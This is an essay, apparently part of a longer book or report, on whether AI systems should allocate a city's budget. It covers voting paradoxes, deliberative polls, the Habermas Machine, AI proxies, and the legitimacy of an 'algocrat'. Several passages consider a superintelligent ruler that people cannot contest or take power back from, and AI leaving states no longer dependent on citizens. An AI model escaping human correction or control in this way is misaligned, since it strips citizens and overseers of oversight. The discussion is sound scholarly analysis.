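The library wins if only first choices count. If the two leading projects go to a run-off, the park beats the library by 60 to 40. Under the Borda count, the clinic wins with 125 points, against 95 for the park and 80 for the library. The clinic would also beat either rival in a straight vote, so there is no cycle. Voting methods also disagreed when scientists ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Two methods picked one set of trajectories, two others picked another, and counting first choices would have picked a third.

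Riker imagined an observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true preferences but still can't predict the outcome without knowing the voting method. A city with a perfect model of every resident would be in the same position.

The city's system avoids Arrow's theorem, though, because it adds up valuations instead of comparing rankings, and totals can't form a cycle. Mackie traces the theorem to economists' belief that comparing one person's welfare with another's is meaningless, and Elster thought the paradoxes came largely from using rankings alone. But adding valuations requires a common scale. A scale in dollars gives rich residents more influence. A scale that gives everyone 100 points to distribute treats a person who can hardly live without the clinic the same as a person who mildly likes it and cares about nothing else. Residents' valuations can't show which scale is right, because they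 have no relative size until somebody chooses a scale.

### What a weekend of discussion changes

Discussion might reduce the problem of cycles without producing agreement. Suppose the options are no park, a small park and a large one. If every resident has a favourite size and likes the others less the further they are from it, rankings are "single-peaked" and majority voting can't cycle. The middle voter's favourite beats every other option, which makes it a natural compromise. A resident who would rather have a large park or none at all than a small one doesn't fit this pattern. Discussion could make more residents' rankings single-peaked by helping them see the options as points on one scale.

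List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation makes people's rankings more single-peaked, using data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers questions, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the questions again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common scale. Across 13 issues, the share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity, but didn't rise on the three that people had already argued about at length, which included whether Australia should become a republic.

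Participants' first choices were more divided after the weekend than before on nine of the thirteen issues, but participants had come closer to agreeing on what they disagreed about. The share of single-peaked rankings rose more among those who knew a lot by the end (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points), which suggests that learning contributed to the increase.

Other results in the study are a bigger problem for anyone trying to find existing preferences. On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that would have beaten each of the others in a head-to-head vote changed over the weekend. In the poll for one Texas utility, 103 participants put new wind or solar plants first before the discussion and 25 put energy conservation first. Afterwards, 65 put wind or solar first and 115 put conservation first. Only 149 of the 232 participants had a clear first choice at the start,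 compared with 224 at the end. Many of those without one at the start probably had no settled preference for a survey to find.

The results don't prove that the later preferences were better. A different selection of briefing materials and experts might have moved people differently. But a system that had allocated money on the Friday would have followed preferences that many participants had dropped by Sunday.

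### The rule is a political choice

Before the city's system can calculate anything, somebody has to choose a rule, a list of options and a set of weights. The earlier example with northern and southern voters showed how much the result depends on the rule. The list matters too, because the smaller park can't win if nobody adds it, however much data the system has on the three original projects. Elster pointed out that social choice theory avoids the question of who controls the agenda by assuming a fixed set of alternatives.

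The weights in an allocation rule can determine who lives. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes a dispute that began in the early 2000s over the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which considered patients' waiting time and the extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether the system discriminated against the elderly and whether it recognised urgent cases. It took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a new algorithm, which weighed ten variables. Medical data could help predict how long a 70-year-old would probably live with a new kidney, but not settle how much those years should count against a 30-year-old's.

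A city could ask residents to choose the rule and the weights, but it would then need another rule to combine their answers. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud conclude that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to represent it. An ordinary poll assumes that a representative sample can speak for everyone. Some online platforms look for statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse, which builds in a preference for common ground. Revel and Pénigaud think such tools can help a public understand itself, but that treating the results as binding decisions would be a dangerous mistake.

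The council's procedures aren't neutral either. Its chair may decide which amendment comes up first, and majority voting is only one possible rule. The argument is therefore no reason to prefer councils to algorithms. But it does rule out the defence that an algorithm needs no political justification because it merely carries out the public's wishes. The people who set up the algorithm have made political choices, and they need some authority to make them.

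### Proxies and the missing encounter

Lazar and Manuali ask how well language models would serve six values from democratic theory. Equality means everyone has the same standing in decisions, and authorisation means citizens control those who act for them and can hold them to account. Participation lets people exercise civic virtue. Conciliation helps people with conflicting interests live together, partly by giving losers clear reasons to accept defeat. Transformation means people's preferences change when they deal with one another, and collective intelligence is the ability to make better decisions by pooling what people know.

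A language model that accurately summarizes thousands of public comments could serve all six values, since officials can't read everything and people may be more willing to take part if somebody registers what they say. Lazar and Manuali are less keen on using models to write compromise statements. Such a statement may win support by being vague, and the people it disappoints can't inspect the calculation that produced it the way they could inspect a vote count.

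Lazar and Manuali are most critical of AI proxies. Even a perfectly accurate proxy would do nothing for participation, because its owner isn't participating. It would also undermine transformation. Proxies extrapolate from what people said in an initial survey, so they treat preferences as static. Lazar and Manuali accept that repeated rounds of questions could fix this, but they see a deeper problem, which is that people would no longer encounter others who disagree with them. They value seeing an issue from another person's side and changing one's mind as a result, even when this doesn't improve the decision.

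The point about static preferences is strong, given how far opinions moved in the deliberative polls. The point about the encounter combines a claim about value with a testable prediction that people need to meet to change their minds.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system that mediates between people who never speak to one another. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a few drafts. The participants then ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to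 produce new versions, which the participants also ranked. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment with 75 groups, one participant in each group acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat an expert.

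The changes of opinion matter more for the question of whether preferences are fixed. Groups became less divided, with the gap between the larger and smaller sides widening by about eight percentage points on average. In the first of three large samples, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups became no less divided. Groups also seemed to converge when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may have come from mediation itself, whether by a person or a machine.

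Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

These results count against the prediction that people have to meet to change their minds. They also raise Elster's worry about conformity, because the researchers had trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse. Majorities grew somewhat more often than minorities. However, groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority didn't move further towards it, and the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. Both findings make simple conformity a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

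Participants wrote their opinions in private, which may have made them more candid. But it also spared them from having to defend a selfish wish in front of the people who would pay for it, and Elster's theory depends on that public defense. They heard from no experts, nobody checked their facts, and they weren't dividing money. Lazar and Manuali argue that almost any method looks good when people calmly discuss questions that mostly don't affect them directly. A budget that closes somebody's library would be a harder test.

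*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later paper, suggests working at a larger scale by dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, though the final one might be too bland to guide a decision. The paper also accepts that participants who never meet may not develop the trust needed to carry out a policy together. The Habermolt platform of 2026, described earlier, removes people from even more of the process. Its agents can join debates by themselves, so an agent may write a thoughtful compromise without its user's opinion changing.

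### If people deliberate first

The complaint that the system freezes preferences would be weak if the city asked residents to go through a process like this, with the nurse's evidence included, and based its budget on what they wanted afterwards. People who had given up on seeing a doctor might learn that they could ask for more, and the parents would know about the six-week waits. Residents would still have to decide on the rule and the weights, but they could discuss those too. The remaining objection is mostly about the value of dealing with one another in person, and the experiments can't show how much that is worth.

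The objection is much stronger if the residents don't deliberate and the system predicts what they would have concluded. A model trained on enough deliberative polls might do this well. Suppose it correctly predicts that the parents would have given up the big park after listening to the nurse. They get the smaller park and the clinic, but they never heard the nurse, so they still want the big park, and the budget is based on preferences they don't have. A citizens' assembly creates a similar gap between the 200 people who change their minds and everyone who stays at home, but its members can at least explain to their neighbours what persuaded them.

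## If an algorithm allocated better, would it have the right to decide?

So far the city's system has tried to give residents what they want, or would want after hearing one another out. A more capable machine could aim to give them what is best. Lechterman's algocrat would do this by following its own judgment about justice and the common good. It has read everything ever digitised, including Confucius, patents, medical databases and restaurant menus. These records favour some groups over others, but they include the scholarship on that bias, which the algocrat uses to correct for it.

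Suppose the city lets such a machine allocate its $12 million budget, and nobody can bribe it. Ten years later, waits at the clinic have fallen from six weeks to one, every district has a park, and the budgets have worked better than the council's did by every measure the city keeps. Residents may still object to a machine making the budgets, even if they have no complaint about the budgets themselves.

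### Judging a ruler by its results

An instrumentalist would struggle to say what that complaint is. Instrumentalists hold that democracies deserve support because they tend to protect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully, make people richer and limit inequality. Lechterman argues that if a machine did all this better, and its makers had dealt with problems such as bias and hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to put it in charge.

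Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, cites the instrumentalist philosopher Richard Arneson for the idea that competence alone gives the right to exercise power, and rejects it. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters have shown themselves incompetent enough to justify restricting who takes part in politics. He proposes epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of Brennan's argument. Neither Arneson nor Brennan could reject an algorithmic ruler merely because nobody elected it.

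They could still doubt that the algorithm governs better. The city adopts only one budget a year, so nobody sees what the council's version would have done, and some effects take decades to show. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political decisions often involve complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. But this doubt applies to the council too, whose members have no better evidence that their budgets work.

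A stronger instrumental defence of elections is that they let people correct mistakes. If the council builds the wrong park, voters can remove the councillors who chose it. Governments already leave some important decisions to unelected experts, such as central bankers. Rost notes that this works because legislatures can monitor the experts, judge their performance and take the power back. All three become harder when the expert understands the legislature far better than it understands the expert.

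Taking the power back also gets harder with time. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. This is apparently far more efficient than sorting by type, but the workers can't find their way around unless the software plots a route for them. A city that let an algocrat write its budgets for ten years could similarly end up with no staff who knew how to write one.

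The choice of decision-maker can also change which options are available. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* explains, a mediocre choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a bad set. Suppose residents would volunteer to maintain a park they had voted for, but not one assigned by a machine. The council could then afford a park if residents voted for it, but not if an algorithm chose it.

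These are good reasons to keep elections as a safeguard until the algorithm has been shown to work, but not to reject it forever. If it continued to allocate better and stayed easy to switch off, and volunteers helped just as much, an instrumentalist would have no objection left.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better which ones those are. But a doctor who knows exactly which operation you need gets the right to perform it mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to rule needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide it.

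Estlund divides the right to rule into two parts. Authority is the moral power to give people a duty by commanding them. Legitimacy is the moral permission to issue and enforce commands, which comes from the process that produced those commands. For example, a state's demand for taxes gives you no duty to pay if the state lacks authority, and jailing you for refusing wrongs you if it lacks legitimacy.

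Expertise isn't enough to give someone the right to rule, as the example of religion shows. If it were enough and one religion were true, its followers could rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubted that the followers knew anything special. Estlund concludes that a claim to expertise justifies power only if it is acceptable from every qualified point of view. The view that one race should rule the others doesn't qualify, so a person who holds it can't defeat an arrangement by objecting on that ground. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so even if the pope knew God's will, that would not make it right to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

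A reasonable doubt is enough to defeat a claim to expertise, even if the doubt turns out to be wrong. Estlund defended this view in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists or the well educated more political power. He worried that educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral judgment. Caplan's research had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that researchers now know to control for those traits, and there could be others nobody has thought of yet. He took no position on whether such traits exist, because it was enough that a reasonable citizen could suspect they do.

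Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority bosses people too, and that some bosses can be legitimate. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement of general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan has a point, because Brennan is neither crazy nor vicious and still rejects equal votes, so democracy might fail the requirement too. A possible answer is that majority rule requires people to accept less, since they don't have to agree that some citizens have better judgment than others. Estlund conjectures that no such comparison could win general acceptance.

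Majority rule still has to do more than treat people fairly. A coin flip would also treat all residents equally, since none of them could influence the outcome, but hardly anyone thinks a coin should set the budget. Estlund therefore wants a procedure that tends to do better than chance, and compares it with a jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, are reasonably good at establishing who is guilty. Similarly, a democratically passed tax can bind someone whom it unjustly overcharges. Democracy only has to be the most accurate of the procedures that people with qualified points of view could all accept. An algocrat could therefore write better budgets than the council and still have no right to set them.

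A budget may need less justification than a tax because it doesn't order residents to do anything. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what could be wrong with letting experts alone decide which values an AI system should follow. One answer is that this gives some people illegitimate authority over others, and another is that it illegitimately coerces the system's users. Steingrüber and Baum find the second more promising, but it works only if the system really coerces its users. A patient who doesn't get a clinic appointment has lost something but hasn't been forced to do anything. However, the patient has to help pay for the clinic and can't take the money elsewhere. Even if an elected council sets the taxes, people who have no choice about paying seem to have some claim to a say in how the city spends the money.

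### Would a perfect record be enough?

A long public record could resolve doubts about an algorithm's expertise. Rost describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, as long as they can judge how well its past directions turned out. Suppose a model has predicted demand for hospital beds more accurately than any official for ten years. Everyone agrees on what a correct prediction is, so even residents who dislike the firm that built the model could accept the forecasts.

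Reasonable residents disagree about what a correct budget is. People who would put the sick first will judge the algocrat's ten-year record differently from people who would put children first. The dispute over how to allocate kidneys in the United States, described earlier, was hard to settle for the same reason. A record can show that the algocrat is good at reaching a goal, but this gives people who reject the goal no reason to accept the budget.

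A good overall record can also hide errors about particular groups, such as the one about Native American voters, which Qi and colleagues found because they looked for it. A resident who suspects the algocrat of a similar error that nobody has looked for is in the same position as Estlund's citizen who distrusts the well educated.

The algocrat is easier to accept than human experts in one respect. Residents don't have to agree that some of them are wiser than others, only that the machine makes better decisions than any of them. But most residents couldn't judge this for themselves, and would have to rely on specialists who said they could. They would then have to accept that these specialists are better judges than they are, which is the kind of comparison Estlund expects people to reject.

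The residents could also vote to put the algocrat in charge. On Estlund's account, that vote could have the same authority as other democratic decisions, and it would give the machine its right to set the budget. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), however, gives a reason to think that the machine's right would not stay democratic for long. Authorisation has to be conditional, but nobody may seem qualified to resist a judgment that people consider superintelligent. The right to vote the algocrat out would protect residents very little if they never dared to use it.

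### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher adapts Estlund's argument about experts to algorithms. The main worry is not that governments collect data in secret, but that they may come to rely on systems whose reasoning humans can't follow. The argument has three steps:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more that public decisions rely on algorithms, the less people can take part in them and understand them.
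3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first step rests on the idea that people who live under coercive decisions must be able to see the reasons for them. Danaher thinks that respecting citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that produce the result, though they don't need to understand every detail. For him, it isn't enough for residents to know roughly what a system is for, as Amazon's workers know that theirs makes better use of the shelves.

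The second step is a prediction, and Danaher gives three reasons for it. Companies and government agencies keep many systems secret. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their programmers often can't say exactly why a system produces a given result. New programs also depend on older ones that other teams wrote, so even someone who understood one program would not understand the whole system.

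But the prediction doesn't hold for every algorithm. With some patience, anyone can check a small equal-shares budget by hand. According to *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, many systems use fairly simple methods such as decision trees. People may overestimate the problem even for complex models, because there are promising ways to explain particular results.

Human institutions are hard to follow too. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) uses the term "Humphreys opacity", after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a process opaque when the people relying on it don't know every step that matters. Bureaucracies create this kind of opacity, and governments have had to recruit skilled specialists to manage it. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* grants that privatisation arguably detaches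 decisions from the public as well. Even in the city, residents know how each councillor voted but can't be sure why.

Danaher doesn't treat the threat as decisive, partly because a system that people understand less might treat them more fairly. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, and that some privileged people may dislike it for that reason. Danaher replies that programmers can build biases into code, but thinks careful design could reduce them. Any gain in fairness would then have to be weighed against the loss of understanding and participation.

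### What the city would have to explain

When a decision concerns one person, that person can ask for reasons that fit the case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on work by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari to require that public authorities connect each outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way the people affected can follow. Suppose a clinic bars anyone who has missed three appointments. The receptionist can state the rule, and a patient who has missed only two can say so. A model might turn the same patient away because people with similar records tend to miss appointments. That prediction may be accurate, but it rests on what other people did, and the patient has no obvious way to contest it. A parks budget raises this problem less because it doesn't single anyone out.

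This requirement doesn't have to exclude machine learning. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* accepts that nobody needs to be able to analyze every output in detail. The city could explain publicly why it adopted the model, and let the patient appeal to an official who must give an answer based on the rules.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the city would owe an explanation to the whole community as well. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. People can live as equals under such power if they authorise and limit it, but they can't do either without knowing how it is used. Any reasonably competent member of the community must therefore be able to find out whether those who govern do so legitimately and with proper authority.

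To show why secrecy undermines authority, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a computer system that picks them at random, tells only them and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town did choose this person, but you can't confirm it. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give its constables authority, because an order that nobody can trace back to the town gives you no reason to obey.

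Because officials owe explanations mainly to the community, they can often meet this duty by explaining the system as a whole. They would have to show which rules it applies, what data it uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its results, and who made the important design choices. Lazar allows that a task can be important enough to justify acting without legitimacy or authority, but a somewhat better parks budget would hardly be that important.

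Publishing the city's code would not be enough. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that technical transparency mainly empowers AI experts from private companies, because ordinary citizens and officials have to rely on them to understand the code. Another popular method is to tell people what to change to get a different decision. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The advice may help them, but they can't question it and dare not ignore it, so it also gives the state more power over their lives. Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, using standards that people have settled politically. The city would then have to defend giving waiting times more weight than green space, and residents could argue about that without reading any code.

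A machine as capable as the algocrat could presumably explain its budgets better than any councillor. That would help meet a demand Rost traces to Rawls, that citizens be able to understand the reasons for political decisions. But residents would still have to find out whether those reasons had actually produced the budget. Rost also cites Habermas's separate demand that laws come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. The algocrat's budgets would not have come from such a discussion, however well it explained them.

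Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, doubts that opacity is the underlying problem. On Volkov's account, opaque government is illegitimate because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own obligations to it. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have those obligations in the relevant sense, so opacity counts less against them than against human rulers. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a new basis for their objection. Stone and Mittelstadt complain more broadly that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with the philosophical writing on it.

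Volkov is right that somebody has to explain why opacity is bad, and Lazar offers one explanation. But even if a machine owes nobody reasons, the city's officials still do, because they chose the system and can switch it off. They can't escape their duties by handing the work to something that has none. Volkov's criticism is strongest against objections to an algocrat that no human controls.

### Is a machine anyone's superior?

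Another objection to the algocrat would apply even if everyone understood its reasoning. Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff have connected the case for democracy to social equality, which also lies behind Stone and Mittelstadt's objection to some people deciding for others. When some people have power over others, they make them their inferiors, even if they treat them well. With the council in charge, the parents who wanted the big park have to live with the small one, but they had as much say as the people who outvoted them. Thomas Christiano adds that equality has to be public, which Rost explains as institutions treating people as equals in ways that those people can recognise.

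Lechterman thinks the algocrat might escape this objection. Unlike a dictator, who lives among the people and enjoys privileges at their expense, the algocrat is not a person, has no continuing social relations with the residents and demands no privileges. People plan picnics around the weather without becoming its inferiors, and perhaps they could plan their city around the algocrat's budget in the same way.

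An obvious reply is that the people who design and run such systems hold power too. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts.

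Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* makes a similar argument about social networks and search engines. Even if their algorithms simply reflected what users already liked, they would favour one idea of political equality over another, because minority opinions would get less chance to win people over. A few companies would also have made that choice for everyone. Aytac would give control of these algorithms to boards of randomly selected citizens.

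The strength of this reply against the algocrat depends on who can alter the algocrat. If only a few people can, they have power over all the other residents, even if they never use it. If the residents share that control equally, none of them is superior to the rest, but they make the final decisions, so the city is still a democracy with a very capable administrator. If nobody can alter the algocrat, the residents have no human superior, so Lechterman's challenge stands, but they also have no way to correct the algocrat.

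Philip Pettit's idea of domination offers an objection to a machine that nobody can alter. Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone can interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that person never does. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes still depends on the master staying kind. Rost applies this to a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler and concludes that it would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Citizens would find it difficult to contest them because they would have to recognise when interference was arbitrary, and the ruler would understand far more than they did. Rost argues that better institutions could not solve this problem and that it calls for new political theory.

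Some people will think that this stretches the idea of domination too far, but the algocrat is closer to the master than to a natural hazard such as a volcano. It judges what the residents should have and can act on that judgment. Nobody says that a volcano dominates the town it destroys, because it makes no decisions about the inhabitants. A fixed formula such as equal shares is closer to the volcano. It can't revise its own rule, so any domination would have to come from the people who chose it or could replace it.

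The objection also depends on a demanding idea of freedom. Lazar understands freedom as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, while republicans such as Pettit want to remove even the possibility. A machine that was certain never to interfere wrongly would leave people free in Lazar's sense but not in Pettit's. Nobody could be certain of that about a real machine, so both views support keeping some way to overrule it.

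### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Whether citizens can overrule a machine also depends on how much power they have over the state that runs it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities on all decision-making tasks. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a society stays free only while it and the state keep each other's power in balance. AGI could upset this balance. A government that automated its officials' decisions and could watch everyone might become despotic. If other groups gained these abilities instead, the state might lose its legitimacy and its capacity to govern, so refusing to use AI could also put a state at risk. Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight.

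Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and fight in the army, and a government that treats them badly risks losing their cooperation. If AI did most of this work and produced most of the wealth, a government would have less to lose by neglecting schools and clinics. Elections might continue, but citizens would have little power left to make the government respect the results.

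An instrumentalist can accept this argument, because it is about how well people would fare. It is also a prediction about a whole economy, and one city's budget software would not bring it about. States that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since they depend less on taxing their people. Many of them are autocratic, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If AI has a similar effect, a lot may depend on how firmly citizens control the state before it stops needing them.

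## What do citizens lose if they no longer make the decisions themselves?

According to the agency objection, residents lose something by not making the decisions themselves, even if they keep firm control of the city and the system allocates the money well. A sceptic can answer that residents never made these decisions, because one resident's vote almost never changes the outcome.

### One vote in sixty million

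Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated how likely a single vote is to decide an American presidential election. Because the states choose the president through an electoral college, a vote is decisive only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. They multiplied the chance that a state would be needed for victory by the chance that it would be tied if it were needed. Using forecasts from the week before the 2008 election, they put the average voter's chance at 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado it was about 1 in 10 million. Someone with the average chance in fifteen elections would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever deciding one.

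The odds are better in a city. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, which assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. If n people vote and the less likely side has a probability p of winning, each voter's chance of being decisive is at least about 2p/n. Suppose 60,000 residents vote in a referendum on the clinic and the less likely side has a 20% chance. Each voter then has at least about a 1 in 150,000 chance of deciding the result. If the better option is worth $20 more to each of the city's 200,000 people, or $4 million in total, the expected value to the city of one vote for it is at least about $27. Ord concludes that the good a vote does can plausibly outweigh the burden on the voter.

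That is a reason to vote, but it doesn't support the agency objection. A 1 in 150,000 chance of deciding the outcome doesn't give a voter control over it, and if the point of voting is to get residents the better option, an algorithm that always picked that option would achieve this more reliably.

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects the argument that democracy is justified because it realises "a kind of autonomy or self-government". You can decide whom to marry, but you can't decide what the city builds, because 200,000 people can't each control the same budget. Kolodny instead defends democracy by appeal to social equality. As the case of the algocrat showed, that appeal is a weak objection to a machine that nobody controls.

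### Doing something together

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl accept that no citizen controls the state but argue that citizens can still be its authors. They begin with Joseph Raz's idea that autonomous people are part authors of their own lives. Most people would rather choose their partner than be assigned one by lottery, even if the match were just as good. To be the author of something, you have to help cause it, and it has to come from your intentions.

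Neither requirement rules out voters. If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, each supporter's vote is one of the many partial causes of the victory, although the candidate would have won without it. And an intention can be one that people share. Two people might intend to paint a house together when neither would want to paint it alone. Lovett and Zuehl adapt an account by the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which the members of a group have a joint intention to do something if they meet three conditions:

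- Each member aims for the group to do it.
- Each member has a plan for contributing, and the plans fit together. One person might plan to paint the front and back of the house, and the other the sides.
- The members respond to one another. Most of them are disposed to do their part only if they think enough others will do theirs.

A law expresses a joint intention when that intention brings the law about in the normal way, and the people who share the intention are the law's joint authors. Lovett and Zuehl illustrate this with Social Security, the American public pension programme created in 1935. Suppose many Democrats wanted to create it together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 for that reason, and would do so only if enough others might join them. If their votes led to the law, they are its joint authors, even though none of them controlled the outcome, just as no single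 player in a jazz quartet controls the song.

A benevolent ruler could enact the same law, and the citizens might be delighted with it, but the law would express only the ruler's intention because their approval would not have produced it. Lovett and Zuehl make a similar point about the American soldiers who helped liberate France. Privates presumably shared the generals' goal, but they could not have organised an invasion of Belgium instead, because the army would have punished them for trying. Citizens of a democracy have other acceptable options and can join together to pursue them.

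The city's system is a harder case than the ruler, because its budget does depend on what residents want. If they had answered the survey differently, the money would have gone elsewhere. But a resident who reports a six-week wait in a survey isn't joining anyone in an effort to build a clinic, and would probably give the same answer if nobody else replied. Shoppers can push up the price of coffee by buying more of it, but nobody would say they decided the price. The parents at the hearing, however, joined other people's effort when they gave up the big park and backed the clinic.

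Citizens can jointly author a decision even when software works out the result. If the southern voters in the earlier equal-shares example campaign for their project, and each approves it because the others are likely to, they meet all three conditions. Voting through an AI proxy might also qualify if the proxy follows its owner's instructions as part of such a campaign, but not if it infers the owner's choices from old data. Lovett and Zuehl reject a legislature chosen by lottery on similar grounds. Its members might vote exactly as everyone else would after the same study, but its laws would not come from what everyone else actually wanted.

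It is less clear how many people have joint intentions about a budget. Many voters would turn out whatever others did, and they choose a party for many different reasons. Most of the residents who elected the council may never have thought about the rail yard, so the council's budget might have only a few hundred authors. Reiter argues in *The Authorship Principle* that representation separates citizens from the power to make laws, even when they elect their representatives. If so, the residents had already lost their authorship to the council before anyone built the system. Lovett and Zuehl reply that voters can shape policy indirectly, by choosing representatives who share their aims and punishing those who depart from them. The residents' authorship, and so what they can lose to the system, therefore depends on how well their elections let them shape policy in this way.

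### Losers and people who pay no attention

The residents who held out for a big park did not intend the budget that passed. Lovett and Zuehl accept that losers author less than winners, but they think most losers still author something. Those who lose today have often won before, and many of the policies they supported are still in force. People can also author the general character of a policy without authoring its details. British citizens who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may all intend it to exist.

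Lovett and Zuehl's account implies that people who lose every time author very little, and they think this is correct. A computed rule could therefore sometimes increase authorship. If a majority vote decided each project separately, the four southern voters might never get a project they had campaigned for, whereas equal shares would give them one.

Lovett and Zuehl also deny that each person's authorship shrinks as the electorate grows. They argue that authorship depends on how much influence the joint intention has, and that an intention shared by millions can have a great deal. This seems to imply that you would lose no autonomy if the whole country voted on whom you should marry. They answer that you would often lose the vote, and that even if you won, you could easily have lost. This explains why people should make their private choices alone, but it also shows that a citizen's authorship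 of public decisions is insecure.

Citizens who pay no attention to politics miss out on this good, so automation would take little of it from them. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, argues that many people who do vote miss out on much of it too. A graduate who knows only that banking involves money and philosophy involves books can't make a very autonomous choice between the two careers, and voters are often in a similar position. In a 1954 test of political knowledge, most Americans couldn't name a single branch of the government. Larry Bartels estimated how people would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. The probability that a voter would choose a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points if everyone had voted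 at random.

People also get many of their opinions from politicians. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. After they debated it on television, almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position adopted it. In one study, state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them about a policy. Stating the legislator's position was enough to change some people's minds, and adding arguments had no further effect. Lovett thinks this kind of influence impairs autonomy when it exploits people's wish to believe their own side is right.

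Voters could look up what they don't know, so their ignorance may be their own choice. Lovett replies with the case of a graduate choosing between two careers who studies both thoroughly, then takes a pill that erases the knowledge just before the deadline. The graduate takes the pill freely, but doing so still makes the choice of career less autonomous.

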